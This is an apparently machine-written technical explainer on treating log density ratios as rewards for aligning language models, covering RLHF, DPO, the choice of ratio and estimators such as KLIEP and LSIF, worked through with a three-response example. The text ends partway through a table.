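# Estimating rewards for language models as density ratios

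## What a density ratio is and why it can serve as a reward

A density ratio is the probability of an outcome under one distribution divided by its probability under another. In language model training, the outcomes are responses to a prompt, and the two distributions are often the responses people prefer and the responses an existing model produces. A response three times as common in the first distribution as in the second has a density ratio of 3. The logarithm of this ratio can serve as a reward, the score that reinforcement learning is designed to increase. Several methods for fitting language models to human preferences estimate density ratios, though not all of them use the term.

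The difficulty behind all of these methods is that text, unlike a chess game, doesn't come with a score. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process with no reward specified. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next piece of text, and the transition appends that piece. Developers therefore have to infer a reward for the finished answer from data about human behaviour or judgement.

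### The probability of a whole response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y with m tokens is the product of these:

```
pi(y|x) = pi(y_1|x) × pi(y_2|x, y_1) × ... × pi(y_m|x, y_1 ... y_(m-1))
```

The symbol pi stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model. The reference policy, pi_ref, is the frozen model from which training starts, and pi_theta is the model in training, with adjustable parameters theta. The distribution p+ covers the responses that human annotators label good for a prompt, and p- covers those they label bad. The word "density" comes from the statistics of continuous quantities, but responses are sequences of limited length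 from a finite vocabulary. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) can therefore treat the set of responses as finite, and the ratio p+(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x) is an ordinary quotient of two probabilities.

The probability of a long response can be too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 6 × 10^-61, but the natural logarithm of that is about -139. Taking logarithms also turns the product over tokens into a sum, and the ratio of two models' probabilities into a difference, log pi_theta(y|x) - log pi_ref(y|x). If pi_theta gives each of those 200 tokens 1.01 times the probability that pi_ref does, the ratio for the response is about 7.3 and the log-ratio is about 2. With the log-ratio as the score, a response equally likely under both models scores zero, and one less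 likely under pi_theta than under pi_ref scores below zero.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The link between density ratios and rewards comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in three phases in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, and the result usually becomes pi_ref. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to the comparisons. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well on r.

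The second phase needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

```
P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = exp r(x, y_1) / [exp r(x, y_1) + exp r(x, y_2)]
                     = sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))
```

Here sigma(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit r by minimising the average of -log sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l is the loser. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to theories of discrete choice, in which a person perceives each option's reward plus random noise and takes the option with the higher total. The logistic formula follows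 if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of r. The derivation below depends on this.

The assumption can also fail outright. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is coherent, but in the pooled data answer 1 beats 2, answer 2 beats 3 and answer 3 beats 1, each with probability two thirds. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(1) > r(2) > r(3) > r(1).

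With a reward model in hand, the last phase solves

```
maximise over pi:   E[r(x, y)] - beta × KL(pi || pi_ref)
```

where E is the average over responses drawn from pi. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

```
KL(pi || pi_ref) = sum over y of pi(y|x) × log[pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)]
```

So the penalty is also a log density ratio, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and beta sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

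### The optimal policy, and the reward read backwards

This objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt, put both terms under one average, divide by -beta, and the task becomes

```
minimise over pi:   E[ log(pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)) - r(x, y)/beta ]
```

Now define the partition function Z(x), the sum over all responses of pi_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta). It depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference but not on pi. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) turns the expression into KL(pi || pi*) - log Z(x), with

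```
pi*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)
```

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so pi* is the optimal policy. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to one. The result predates its use in preference training, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work.

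The formula is hard to use in the forward direction because of Z. Zeng and colleagues put the vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of open models, at 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^1000 different responses of 200 tokens. Nobody can sum over those. Run backwards, though, the formula gives something useful. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

```
r(x, y) = beta × log[pi*(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)] + beta × log Z(x)
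```

The reward of a response is beta times the log density ratio between the optimal policy and the reference, plus a constant for each prompt. This equation is the reason a density ratio can serve as a reward. Higuchi and Suzuki go as far as to describe the existing preference methods as ways of estimating the ratio of the aligned model to the reference. (They print the exponent as -r/beta. The minus sign is a slip, since it would make high-reward responses rarer.)

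The awkward Z term now drops out whenever the comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, because both rewards contain the same beta × log Z(x) and the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in the place of pi* and arrived at direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises the average over preference pairs of

```
-log sigma( beta × log[pi_theta(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_w|x)]
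          - beta × log[pi_theta(y_l|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x)] )
```

*BSO* (2026) combines the two logarithms, so the loss depends on a single ratio, [pi_theta(y_w|x) × pi_ref(y_l|x)] / [pi_theta(y_l|x) × pi_ref(y_w|x)]. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The implicit reward is beta × log[pi_theta(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)]. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by sigma(implicit reward of the loser minus that of the winner), so pairs that the model orders wrongly count for more. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

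Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution does not restrict which rewards a model can express, provided pi_ref gives every response nonzero probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form beta × log(pi/pi_ref), the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

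In practice DPO and RLHF can still produce different results. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods on a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, completed the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. Over 22 training runs across the methods compared, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum here, so the result is evidence that DPO optimises well on a small problem. Zeng and colleagues report that PPO did better on a dialogue dataset, where GPT-4 as judge preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%.

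They also reproduce a toy case that isolates one cause. The reference gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. RLHF puts all probability on the first answer, but the DPO loss is just as low if part of that probability moves to the third, which does not appear in the data. This difference depends on the reference probability being exactly zero, which makes the KL penalty infinite for any policy that uses the third answer. If the reference gave that answer a small positive probability, the single comparison would leave its reward undetermined under RLHF too. Still, the case shows that a loss built from pairs constrains only the responses in those pairs.

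### One prompt, three responses

As an example that will recur, suppose pi_ref answers a certain prompt in only three ways, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain, on average, 500 As, 300 Bs and 200 Cs. Suppose annotators mark 150 of the As, 175 of the Bs and 175 of the Cs as good. Then alpha, the share of reference responses labelled preferred, is 500/1,000 = 0.5. The 500 accepted responses give p+ = (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), and the 500 rejected responses give p- = (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). By construction, the reference is a mixture of the two, pi_ref = alpha × p+ + (1 - alpha) × p-.

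| Response | pi_ref | p+ | p- | p+/pi_ref | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | -0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.56 |

B and C are equally common among the accepted responses, but C earns a higher reward because the reference produces it less often. Annotators accepted 87.5% of the Cs and 58% of the Bs. For data of this kind, the ratio is a response's acceptance rate divided by alpha. It therefore cannot exceed 1/alpha, here 2, which a response would reach if annotators always accepted it. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this upper bound in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. They also point out that p+ is defined by a given annotator's labels and isn't meant to represent a preference all humans share.

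With the last column as the reward and beta = 1, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward), which is the density ratio. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, 0.3 × 1.17 = 0.35 and 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35. They already sum to one, so Z = 1 and the optimal policy is exactly p+. Its average reward and its KL divergence from pi_ref are both 0.097, so its objective value is zero. Staying at pi_ref gives -0.097. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 0.56 but a KL penalty of 1.61. Adding 3 to all three rewards would raise Z to about 20 but would not change the optimal policy.

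The optimum depends on beta. With the same rewards, it moves to about (0.15, 0.34, 0.51) when beta = 0.5, and stays closer to the reference, at (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), when beta = 2. Multiplying the log-ratio by beta recovers p+ at any beta.

Recovering p+ is also only a modest improvement. A policy equal to p+ still answers A 30% of the time, and annotators with the same habits would accept about 60% of its responses, up from 50%. At beta = 0.5, they would accept 69%.

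If these log-ratios are the rewards behind people's choices, then under the Bradley–Terry model C beats A with probability 1.75/(1.75 + 0.6), or 74%. DPO training starts at pi_theta = pi_ref, where every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Over many comparisons of C with A, the average loss is lowest when C is 1.17 times as likely as A under pi_theta, the same ratio as in p+.

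In this example the ratio orders the responses by acceptance rate, but some ways of assembling data don't guarantee this order. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) studies ranked lists, where a response can be the better item in some comparisons and the worse item in others, and defines the ratio as preferred over non-preferred. This ratio reflects the true ranking if the weights are chosen so that how often a response appears on the preferred side, relative to the non-preferred side, never increases down the ranking.

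### Where the ratios come from

The same ratio also has established uses in importance weighting and inverse reinforcement learning. An importance weight is a density ratio that lets samples from one distribution stand in for samples from another. Weighting each A from the reference by 0.6, each B by 1.17 and each C by 1.75 gives the 1,000 draws the proportions of p+. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to score well on it. The equation for r above is an example, since it starts from an optimal policy and returns the reward that the policy must have been maximising.

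Outside a toy example, nobody can write down p+; we have only samples. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) describe the general task as learning a function that approximates the ratio of two distributions from samples of both, most commonly by training a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart.

Four kinds of data can be used to estimate the ratio. Labels mark single responses as good or bad, as in the example, and give samples of p+ and p- directly. Preference pairs record which of two responses won, and Kim and colleagues interpret DPO as ratio estimation from such pairs. Demonstrations are responses written by people or by a stronger model. They provide samples only of p+, so the samples of p- must come from elsewhere, typically the model's own output. The fourth source is a pair of existing models, one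 trained further than the other. For any response, subtracting the less-trained model's log-probability from the further-trained model's gives the log-ratio without any fitting, though whether it tracks quality depends on what the further training rewarded.

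## Choosing which two distributions to compare

The choice of ratio determines what data a method needs and what its ideal policy is, regardless of how the method estimates the ratio. Most methods use one of the ratios below. Derivations and example figures without citations are original calculations.

| Ratio | Samples needed | What a high value means | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p+/pi_ref | Approved responses and reference responses | Annotators approve this response more often than average | p+, at beta = 1 |
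| p+/p- | Approved and rejected responses | The odds of approval are high | pi_ref × p+/p-, rescaled, at beta = 1 |
| Expert/current policy | Demonstrations and fresh responses from the model in training | The expert gives this response more often than the model does | The expert's distribution, with no KL penalty |

### Preferred responses over reference responses

Suppose annotators read responses from pi_ref and mark each one good or bad. Then p+ is the distribution of a reference response given that it got a good mark, and Bayes' rule says

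```
p+(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) × p(good|x, y) / p(good|x)

p+(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) = p(good|x, y) / p(good|x)
```

This is the rule from the three-response example, where alpha was the average chance of approval and the individual chances were 0.3 for A, 0.583 for B and 0.875 for C.

Matching p+ therefore means imitating the reference model conditioned on approval. Developers could get the same policy with no training at all, by drawing from pi_ref, showing each response to an annotator and throwing away the rejects. That explains why matching p+ raised average approval only from 0.50 to 0.60 in the example. In general, average approval under p+ is

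```
p(good|x) + Var[p(good|x, y)] / p(good|x)
```

where the variance is over responses from pi_ref. Here it is 0.050, which accounts for the gain of 0.10. A reference model whose responses are all equally acceptable gains nothing, even if they are all equally poor.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves a related result for any rule that filters a model's responses before fine-tuning on those that pass. The gain in win rate over the original model is the covariance between a response's chance of passing the filter and its average chance of winning a comparison, divided by the average pass rate. A stricter filter can therefore do better than simple approval if it still selects the responses annotators prefer.

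The mixture assumption comes from the same labelling process. Every reference response is labelled either good or bad, so for each prompt pi_ref equals p(good|x) × p+ plus p(bad|x) × p-. Higuchi and Suzuki start from this identity and assume that p(good|x) has the same value, alpha, for every prompt. Several methods for labelled responses rely on this assumption.

The identity holds by definition, but a constant alpha is an assumption, and it fails when prompts differ in difficulty. If annotators approve 90% of the responses to an easy prompt and 10% of those to a hard one, the ratio can reach 1.11 for the easy prompt and 10 for the hard one. A constant alpha of 0.5 caps it at 2 for both. A wrong alpha can also imply a negative probability. With 0.6 in place of 0.5 in the running example, the implied probability of C among rejected responses is (0.2 - 0.6 × 0.35)/0.4, which is -0.025.

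Takahashi and colleagues set alpha to the share of preferred labels in each of their training sets, 0.39 in one and 0.5 in the other. They acknowledge that the approval rate may vary by prompt in both sets, and suggest estimating a separate alpha for each prompt with a small model.

### Preferred responses over non-preferred responses

Applying Bayes' rule to the rejected responses as well, and dividing, removes pi_ref:

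```
p+(y|x) / p-(y|x) = [p(good|x, y) / p(bad|x, y)] × [p(bad|x) / p(good|x)]
```

This ratio is the odds of approval times a constant that depends on the prompt. In the example the constant is 1, and the ratios are 0.43 for A, 1.4 for B and 7 for C. The order is the same as with pi_ref in the denominator, because odds rise with probability, but the spacing is much wider. C's ratio is 2.9 times A's when the denominator is pi_ref and 16 times A's when it is p-.

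With log(p+/p-) as the reward and beta = 1, we get the ideal policy by multiplying each reference probability by its ratio p+/p- and rescaling the products so that they sum to 1. The products are 0.214, 0.42 and 1.4, so the policy is (0.105, 0.206, 0.688) and its average approval is 0.75.

Some existing methods have this target. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang et al., 2025) proposes a loss called KLDO, which is lowest when the implicit reward equals log(p+/p-) up to a constant. The optimal policy for the KL version of the method in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* is proportional to pi_ref × (p+/p-)^(1/beta).

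Lowering beta sharpens either target because it raises the exponent 1/beta. The next table uses each log-ratio as a fixed reward and varies beta. Rounding can make a row sum to 1.01.

| Ratio | beta | A | B | C | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pi_ref) | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| p+/pi_ref | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| p+/pi_ref | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
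| p+/pi_ref | 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| p+/pi_ref | 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| p+/p- | 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| p+/p- | 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| p+/p- | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

With p+/pi_ref, setting beta to 1/2 squares the approval probability, so the policy is the reference model conditioned on approval by two independent annotators. Setting beta to 1/3 conditions it on approval by three. As beta approaches zero, both ratios lead to a policy that always answers C and gets 0.875 approval, the highest approval possible in this example.

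The table also shows that much of the apparent advantage of p+/p- comes from an effectively lower beta. Both p+/pi_ref at beta = 1/3 and p+/p- at beta = 1 give an average approval of 0.75 and a KL divergence from pi_ref of about 0.6. Comparing two methods at the same nominal beta can therefore be misleading if they estimate different ratios.

Changing beta doesn't remove every difference between p+/pi_ref and p+/p-. Suppose annotators approve one response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At alpha = 0.5, the two responses have almost equal values of p+/pi_ref, 1.98 and 1.998, but their values of p+/p- are 99 and 999. A few careless labels could produce the gap between 99 and 999. If annotators never reject a response, p+/p- is infinite, while p+/pi_ref reaches its maximum of 1/alpha.

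The two ratios also differ in how large beta can be before the policy ranks responses incorrectly. Even when the reward ranks responses correctly, the policy can favour a worse one that pi_ref produces often. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* gives a condition that prevents this. For each neighbouring pair in the ranking where pi_ref favours the worse response, beta must not exceed the gap in the log-ratio divided by log(pi_ref(worse)/pi_ref(better)). In the example, beta can be as high as 2.3 with p+/p- but only 1 with p+/pi_ref. At that limit of 1, the policy trained with p+/pi_ref equals p+, and B and C tie at 0.35.

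If the aim is to get the most approval for a given KL divergence, the reward should be the approval probability itself rather than either log-ratio. Zhang and Ranganath make the equivalent point about win rates, where the ideal policy is proportional to pi_ref × exp(average win probability/beta). In the example, using a log-ratio instead lowers average approval by less than 0.003 at a KL divergence of about 0.6.

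A sharper target is useful only if training can reach it. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and compared the win rates they observed on one dataset with those each method's ideal policy should achieve. Fine-tuning on chosen responses did about as well as predicted, but RLHF and weakly regularised DPO fell well short. Across variants of the RLHF objective, win rate was clearly associated with training loss (p < 0.001) but not with beta (p = 0.13). These results come from one small model, and a trained judge model supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts. Still, they are a reason not to treat the table above as a forecast of how trained models will perform.

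### Expert responses over the current policy's

Demonstrations contain no rejected responses, so the denominator of the ratio has to come from the model's own output. The reward is log[p_E(y|x)/pi_theta(y|x)], where p_E is the expert's distribution and pi_theta is the model's. Its average over the model's responses is -KL(pi_theta || p_E), which reaches its maximum of zero when the two distributions are equal. Every response then has a ratio of 1 and a reward of zero. The denominator changes as the model trains, so developers have to keep drawing new responses and re-estimating the ratio. SPIN, a method that Takahashi and colleagues discuss, does this by repeatedly training a model to distinguish demonstrations from its own current output.

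This reward does not depend on approval. Suppose the experts in the example answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, perhaps because A is the quickest to write. At the start of training, when the current policy is pi_ref, the ratios are 1.2, 1 and 0.5, so they rank the answers in the opposite order from the annotators. A policy that matched the experts perfectly would get 0.44 approval, less than the reference model gets.

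Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, found that real data can show this kind of disagreement. They also show that the RLHF objective leads to p_H, the distribution of answers that people give, only if the reward equals beta × log(p_H/pi_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The result requires p_H and pi_ref to cover the same responses, since no finite reward can make the policy produce a response that the reference never produces. If pi_ref already equals p_H, any reward that varies between responses to the same prompt moves the policy away from human behaviour.

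To test whether preferences follow this ratio, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of human answers. They scored each response by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. On held-out prompts, the human answer scored higher than the original model's answer in essentially every case. But the scores predicted preferences only weakly in three comparison datasets, including one where people had written all the answers. Among responses of similar length, agreement with the preference labels fell to chance or below.

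The fine-tuned models only approximate p_H, so this doesn't directly measure the true ratio. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on human answers from online forums, giving more weight to answers that readers had upvoted. Compared with equal weighting, stronger weighting lowered the likelihood that the models assigned to unseen human answers. The same happened when the weights favoured unpopular answers, and when the researchers shuffled the weights at random.

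A forum answer isn't a demonstration of how an assistant should behave, though. Developers can ask demonstrators to write answers that annotators would approve, and whether an expert ratio tracks preferences depends heavily on the instructions demonstrators receive.

### Pairs from the reference model

Preference pairs give samples of chosen and rejected responses, and if both responses come independently from pi_ref, their distributions have a simple form. Let w(y) be the average win rate of response y, meaning its chance of beating a fresh response from pi_ref to the same prompt. A chosen y may have been either the first response in the pair or the second, and each case contributes pi_ref(y|x) × w(y). Therefore

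```
chosen(y|x)   = 2 × pi_ref(y|x) × w(y)
rejected(y|x) = 2 × pi_ref(y|x) × (1 - w(y))
```

Zhang and Ranganath give the formula for the distribution of chosen responses up to a constant, which must be 2 because w averages one half over pi_ref. The ratio of chosen to reference is 2w(y), which never exceeds 2. The ratio of chosen to rejected is w(y)/(1 - w(y)), the odds that y wins. Averaging the chosen and rejected distributions gives pi_ref, so building pairs this way fixes alpha at 0.5 for every prompt, however hard the prompt is.

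All of this requires only the probability that one response beats another, not the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which studies policies that draw several responses and keep the best, likewise notes that a win rate is well defined without that model.

The ratio therefore exists even for the circular preferences described earlier, where answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. If the reference produces all three equally often, each has an average win rate of one half and every ratio is 1, so no answer is rewarded over another. If the reference produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their win rates become 0.52, 0.45 and 0.53. Answer 3 then has the highest win rate, but only because it faces answer 1 so often.

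Imitating chosen responses gives only a limited improvement here too. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the resulting policy beats the reference with probability 0.5 plus twice the variance of w, which can't exceed two thirds. The bound comes from comparing the chosen response in a pair with an independent third response, where all three are sampled from pi_ref. If annotators follow a strict ranking, the chosen response loses to the third only when the third is the best of the three, which happens one time in three. Noisy or circular preferences can only lower the win probability.

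Chosen responses from pairs also have a different distribution from approved responses, even with the same model and annotators. Suppose, as before, that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the log-ratio rewards in the example. The win rates are then 0.40 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.65 for C, and the chosen distribution is (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), whereas the distribution of approved responses from single labels was p+ = (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). The chosen responses include more As because half of A's opponents are also As, and one of the two has to win. A policy that imitated the chosen responses would have an approval rate of 0.55 and beat the reference only 52% of the time.

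### Responses written by other models

In practice, the responses often come from models other than pi_ref. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* used five instruction-tuned models to write the candidates for its ranked data, then trained different base models on them. Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia and LLaMA models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses those models hadn't written. The mixture of preferred and non-preferred responses then equals the distribution of the models that wrote them, which need not equal pi_ref.

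*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps the two apart by writing mu for the distribution that supplies the responses. For labelled responses, the first ratio becomes

```
p+(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) = [p(good|x, y) / p(good|x)] × [mu(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)]
```

where p(good|x) is now the average approval of responses from mu. The extra factor rewards a response simply because the other models write it more often than the reference does. Suppose mu gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ratios to pi_ref are then 1.24, 0.50 and 1.13, and A gets the highest reward although annotators approve it only 30% of the time.

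The ratio p+/p- doesn't have this problem with single labels, because mu appears in both distributions and cancels. With the same mu, the values are 0.68, 2.23 and 11.1. Each is 1.59 times its old value, and multiplying the ratio by a constant for a given prompt doesn't change the ideal policy. This is a strong practical reason to use p+/p- when the data don't come from pi_ref, as long as mu gives every response that matters some probability. The alternative is to correct the data with importance weights, which requires knowing or estimating mu/pi_ref.

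For pairs, the protection is only partial. If both responses come from mu, the ratio of chosen to rejected is still the odds of winning, in this case against another response from mu. If a strong model writes one side of each pair and a weak model the other, authorship affects the ratio again. A mediocre answer typical of the strong model can then have a higher ratio than a better answer typical of the weak model, because the first is compared with the weak model's answers and the second with the strong model's.

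Even when the source of the responses doesn't matter, p+ reflects the labels of particular annotators rather than quality itself. These annotators can be models. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled one of the datasets that Takahashi and colleagues used, and a reward model produced the rankings in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*.

The meaning of the labels also depends on which alternatives the dataset offers. Haldar and colleagues distinguish preference data from compliance–refusal data. In both, the preferred response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the non-preferred response is a compliant answer. For a harmless prompt, preference data pairs a better answer with a worse one, whereas compliance–refusal data pairs a preferred answer with a refusal. Haldar and colleagues recommend compliance–refusal data for safety training and report that it made their models more robust to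 attempts to bypass their safeguards. However, a ratio estimated from such data carries little information about which of two helpful answers to a harmless prompt is better.

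## Choosing an estimator

When only samples are available, fitting one model to the numerator's samples and another to the denominator's, then dividing, works badly for text. If one estimate is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, their ratio is 50% too high. Small errors also build up over tokens. As in the earlier 200-token example, an error of 1% per token can make the estimate for the whole response wrong by a factor of about 7.

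Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, reject separate estimation because of this accumulation of error. Separate estimation also wastes effort, because each model has to learn spelling, grammar and subject matter, most of which is common to both sets of responses and cancels in the ratio. Direct methods learn the ratio without estimating either distribution. *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (2016) applies this idea to image generators trained against a discriminator, and treats the discriminator's training as density ratio estimation.

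### The classifier method

Draw n_num responses from the numerator distribution p_num and n_den from the denominator distribution p_den. Pool them, and train a discriminator to output D(y), the probability that response y came from the numerator. The usual loss is -log D(y) for a numerator sample and -log(1 - D(y)) for a denominator sample. On average, response y contributes

```
-n_num × p_num(y) × log D(y) - n_den × p_den(y) × log(1 - D(y))
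```

Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

```
D(y) / (1 - D(y)) = (n_num / n_den) × (p_num(y) / p_den(y))

log[p_num(y) / p_den(y)] = log-odds(y) - log(n_num / n_den)
```

The odds equal the density ratio times the class-size ratio, so the log-odds need a correction when the classes differ in size. Xiao, Li and colleagues derive the same correction, although a later equation in their paper multiplies by the class-size ratio where it should divide.

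In the running example, suppose we draw 100 responses from p+ and 100 from p-, and C appears 35 times among the preferred responses and 5 times among the non-preferred. The discriminator should then output 35/40 for C, which gives odds of 7, the true ratio. With 400 preferred draws instead of 100, C would appear 140 times among the preferred responses and still 5 among the non-preferred, so the odds would be 28. Dividing by the class-size ratio of 4 gives 7 again.

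Without the correction, every log-ratio would be too high by log 4, or 1.39. This error matters if the ratio is used as an importance weight or if the policy's own probabilities have to match it, but not if the log-ratio is used only as a reward, because adding a constant for each prompt then makes no difference.

Suppose that C appears only twice among the 100 non-preferred draws, though its true probability there is still 0.05. The estimated ratio rises from 7 to 17.5. C appears two times or fewer in about 12% of such samples. In about 0.6% of them it doesn't appear at all, and the estimate is infinite. Three fewer As would move A's ratio only from 0.43 to 0.45. The standard error of the estimated log-ratio is about 0.46 for C and 0.17 for A.

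The estimate is therefore least reliable for responses that are rare under the denominator distribution, which often have the highest rewards. With pi_ref as the denominator, C appears about 20 times in 100 draws, and the standard error of its log-ratio falls to 0.24.

Counting doesn't work for real text because a given 200-token response will almost never appear twice. A neural discriminator has to generalise from similar responses. Its estimate for an unusual response depends on which responses the network treats as similar and how many of those the sample contains.

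### KLIEP, LSIF and kernel mean matching

Besides classification, *TokenRatio* (2026) lists KLIEP and LSIF as widely used estimators.

**KLIEP**, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, chooses a ratio function r so that the numerator samples are as likely as possible under r × p_den, where p_den is the denominator distribution. It does this by maximising the average of log r over the numerator samples. Because r × p_den has to be a probability distribution, r must be non-negative and must average 1 over the denominator samples. Without the second condition, doubling r everywhere would always increase the average of log r.

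**LSIF**, least-squares importance fitting, minimises the squared difference between r and the true ratio r*, averaged over the denominator distribution. Since r* is unknown, it looks as if nobody could compute this, but expanding the square solves the problem:

```
½ E_den[(r - r*)²] = ½ E_den[r²] - E_den[r × r*] + constant
                   = ½ E_den[r²] - E_num[r] + constant
```

Here E_den and E_num are averages over the denominator and numerator distributions. The second line follows because p_den × r* is p_num.

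**Kernel mean matching** weights the denominator samples so that their average features match those of the numerator samples. The features come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are. With too few features, the weights can be badly wrong. Suppose responses A, B and C are 10, 20 and 30 words long, and length is the only feature. Giving A, B and C weights of 0.68, 0 and 10.5 in the samples from p- makes the average length 20.5 words, the same as under p+, even though B has zero weight. The basic method also gives weights only for the denominator samples, so it cannot score new responses.

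The original papers credit LSIF to different researchers. *TokenRatio* and *BSO* attribute it to Huang and colleagues (2006). *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020) attributes it to Kanamori and colleagues (2009) and lists work by Huang and colleagues under moment matching, the family that includes kernel mean matching.

### The Bregman form

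KLIEP, LSIF and logistic regression are versions of one loss. Take a convex function f and draw its tangent at the estimate r. The Bregman divergence is the height of f above that tangent at the true ratio r*:

```
B(r*, r) = f(r*) - f(r) - f'(r) × (r* - r)
```

It is zero when r = r* and, if f is strictly convex, positive otherwise. Averaging over the denominator distribution gives

```
E_den[B(r*, r)] = E_den[f(r*)] + E_den[f'(r) × r - f(r)] - E_den[f'(r) × r*]
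```

The unknown r* remains in two terms. E_den[f(r*)] doesn't depend on the estimate, so we can ignore it. In the last term, p_den × r* is again p_num, which turns the average over the denominator into one over the numerator. What remains is

```
loss(r) = E_den[f'(r) × r - f(r)] - E_num[f'(r)]
```

We can compute both terms as averages over samples. For example, if f(t) = (t - 1)²/2, then f'(r) = r - 1 and the loss is the LSIF loss, ½ E_den[r²] - E_num[r] plus a constant. Kato and Teshima credit this framework to Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, and in their table they list kernel mean matching under the same convex function as LSIF.

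The choice of f determines how much errors at large ratios count. If the estimate is off by a small proportion e where the true ratio is r, the penalty per sample from the denominator distribution is about ½e² × r² × f''(r). The last two columns of the table compare this penalty with that for the same proportional error at a ratio of 1.

| Method | f(t) | Loss | Penalty at ratio 7 | Penalty at ratio 100 |
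|---|---|---|---|---|
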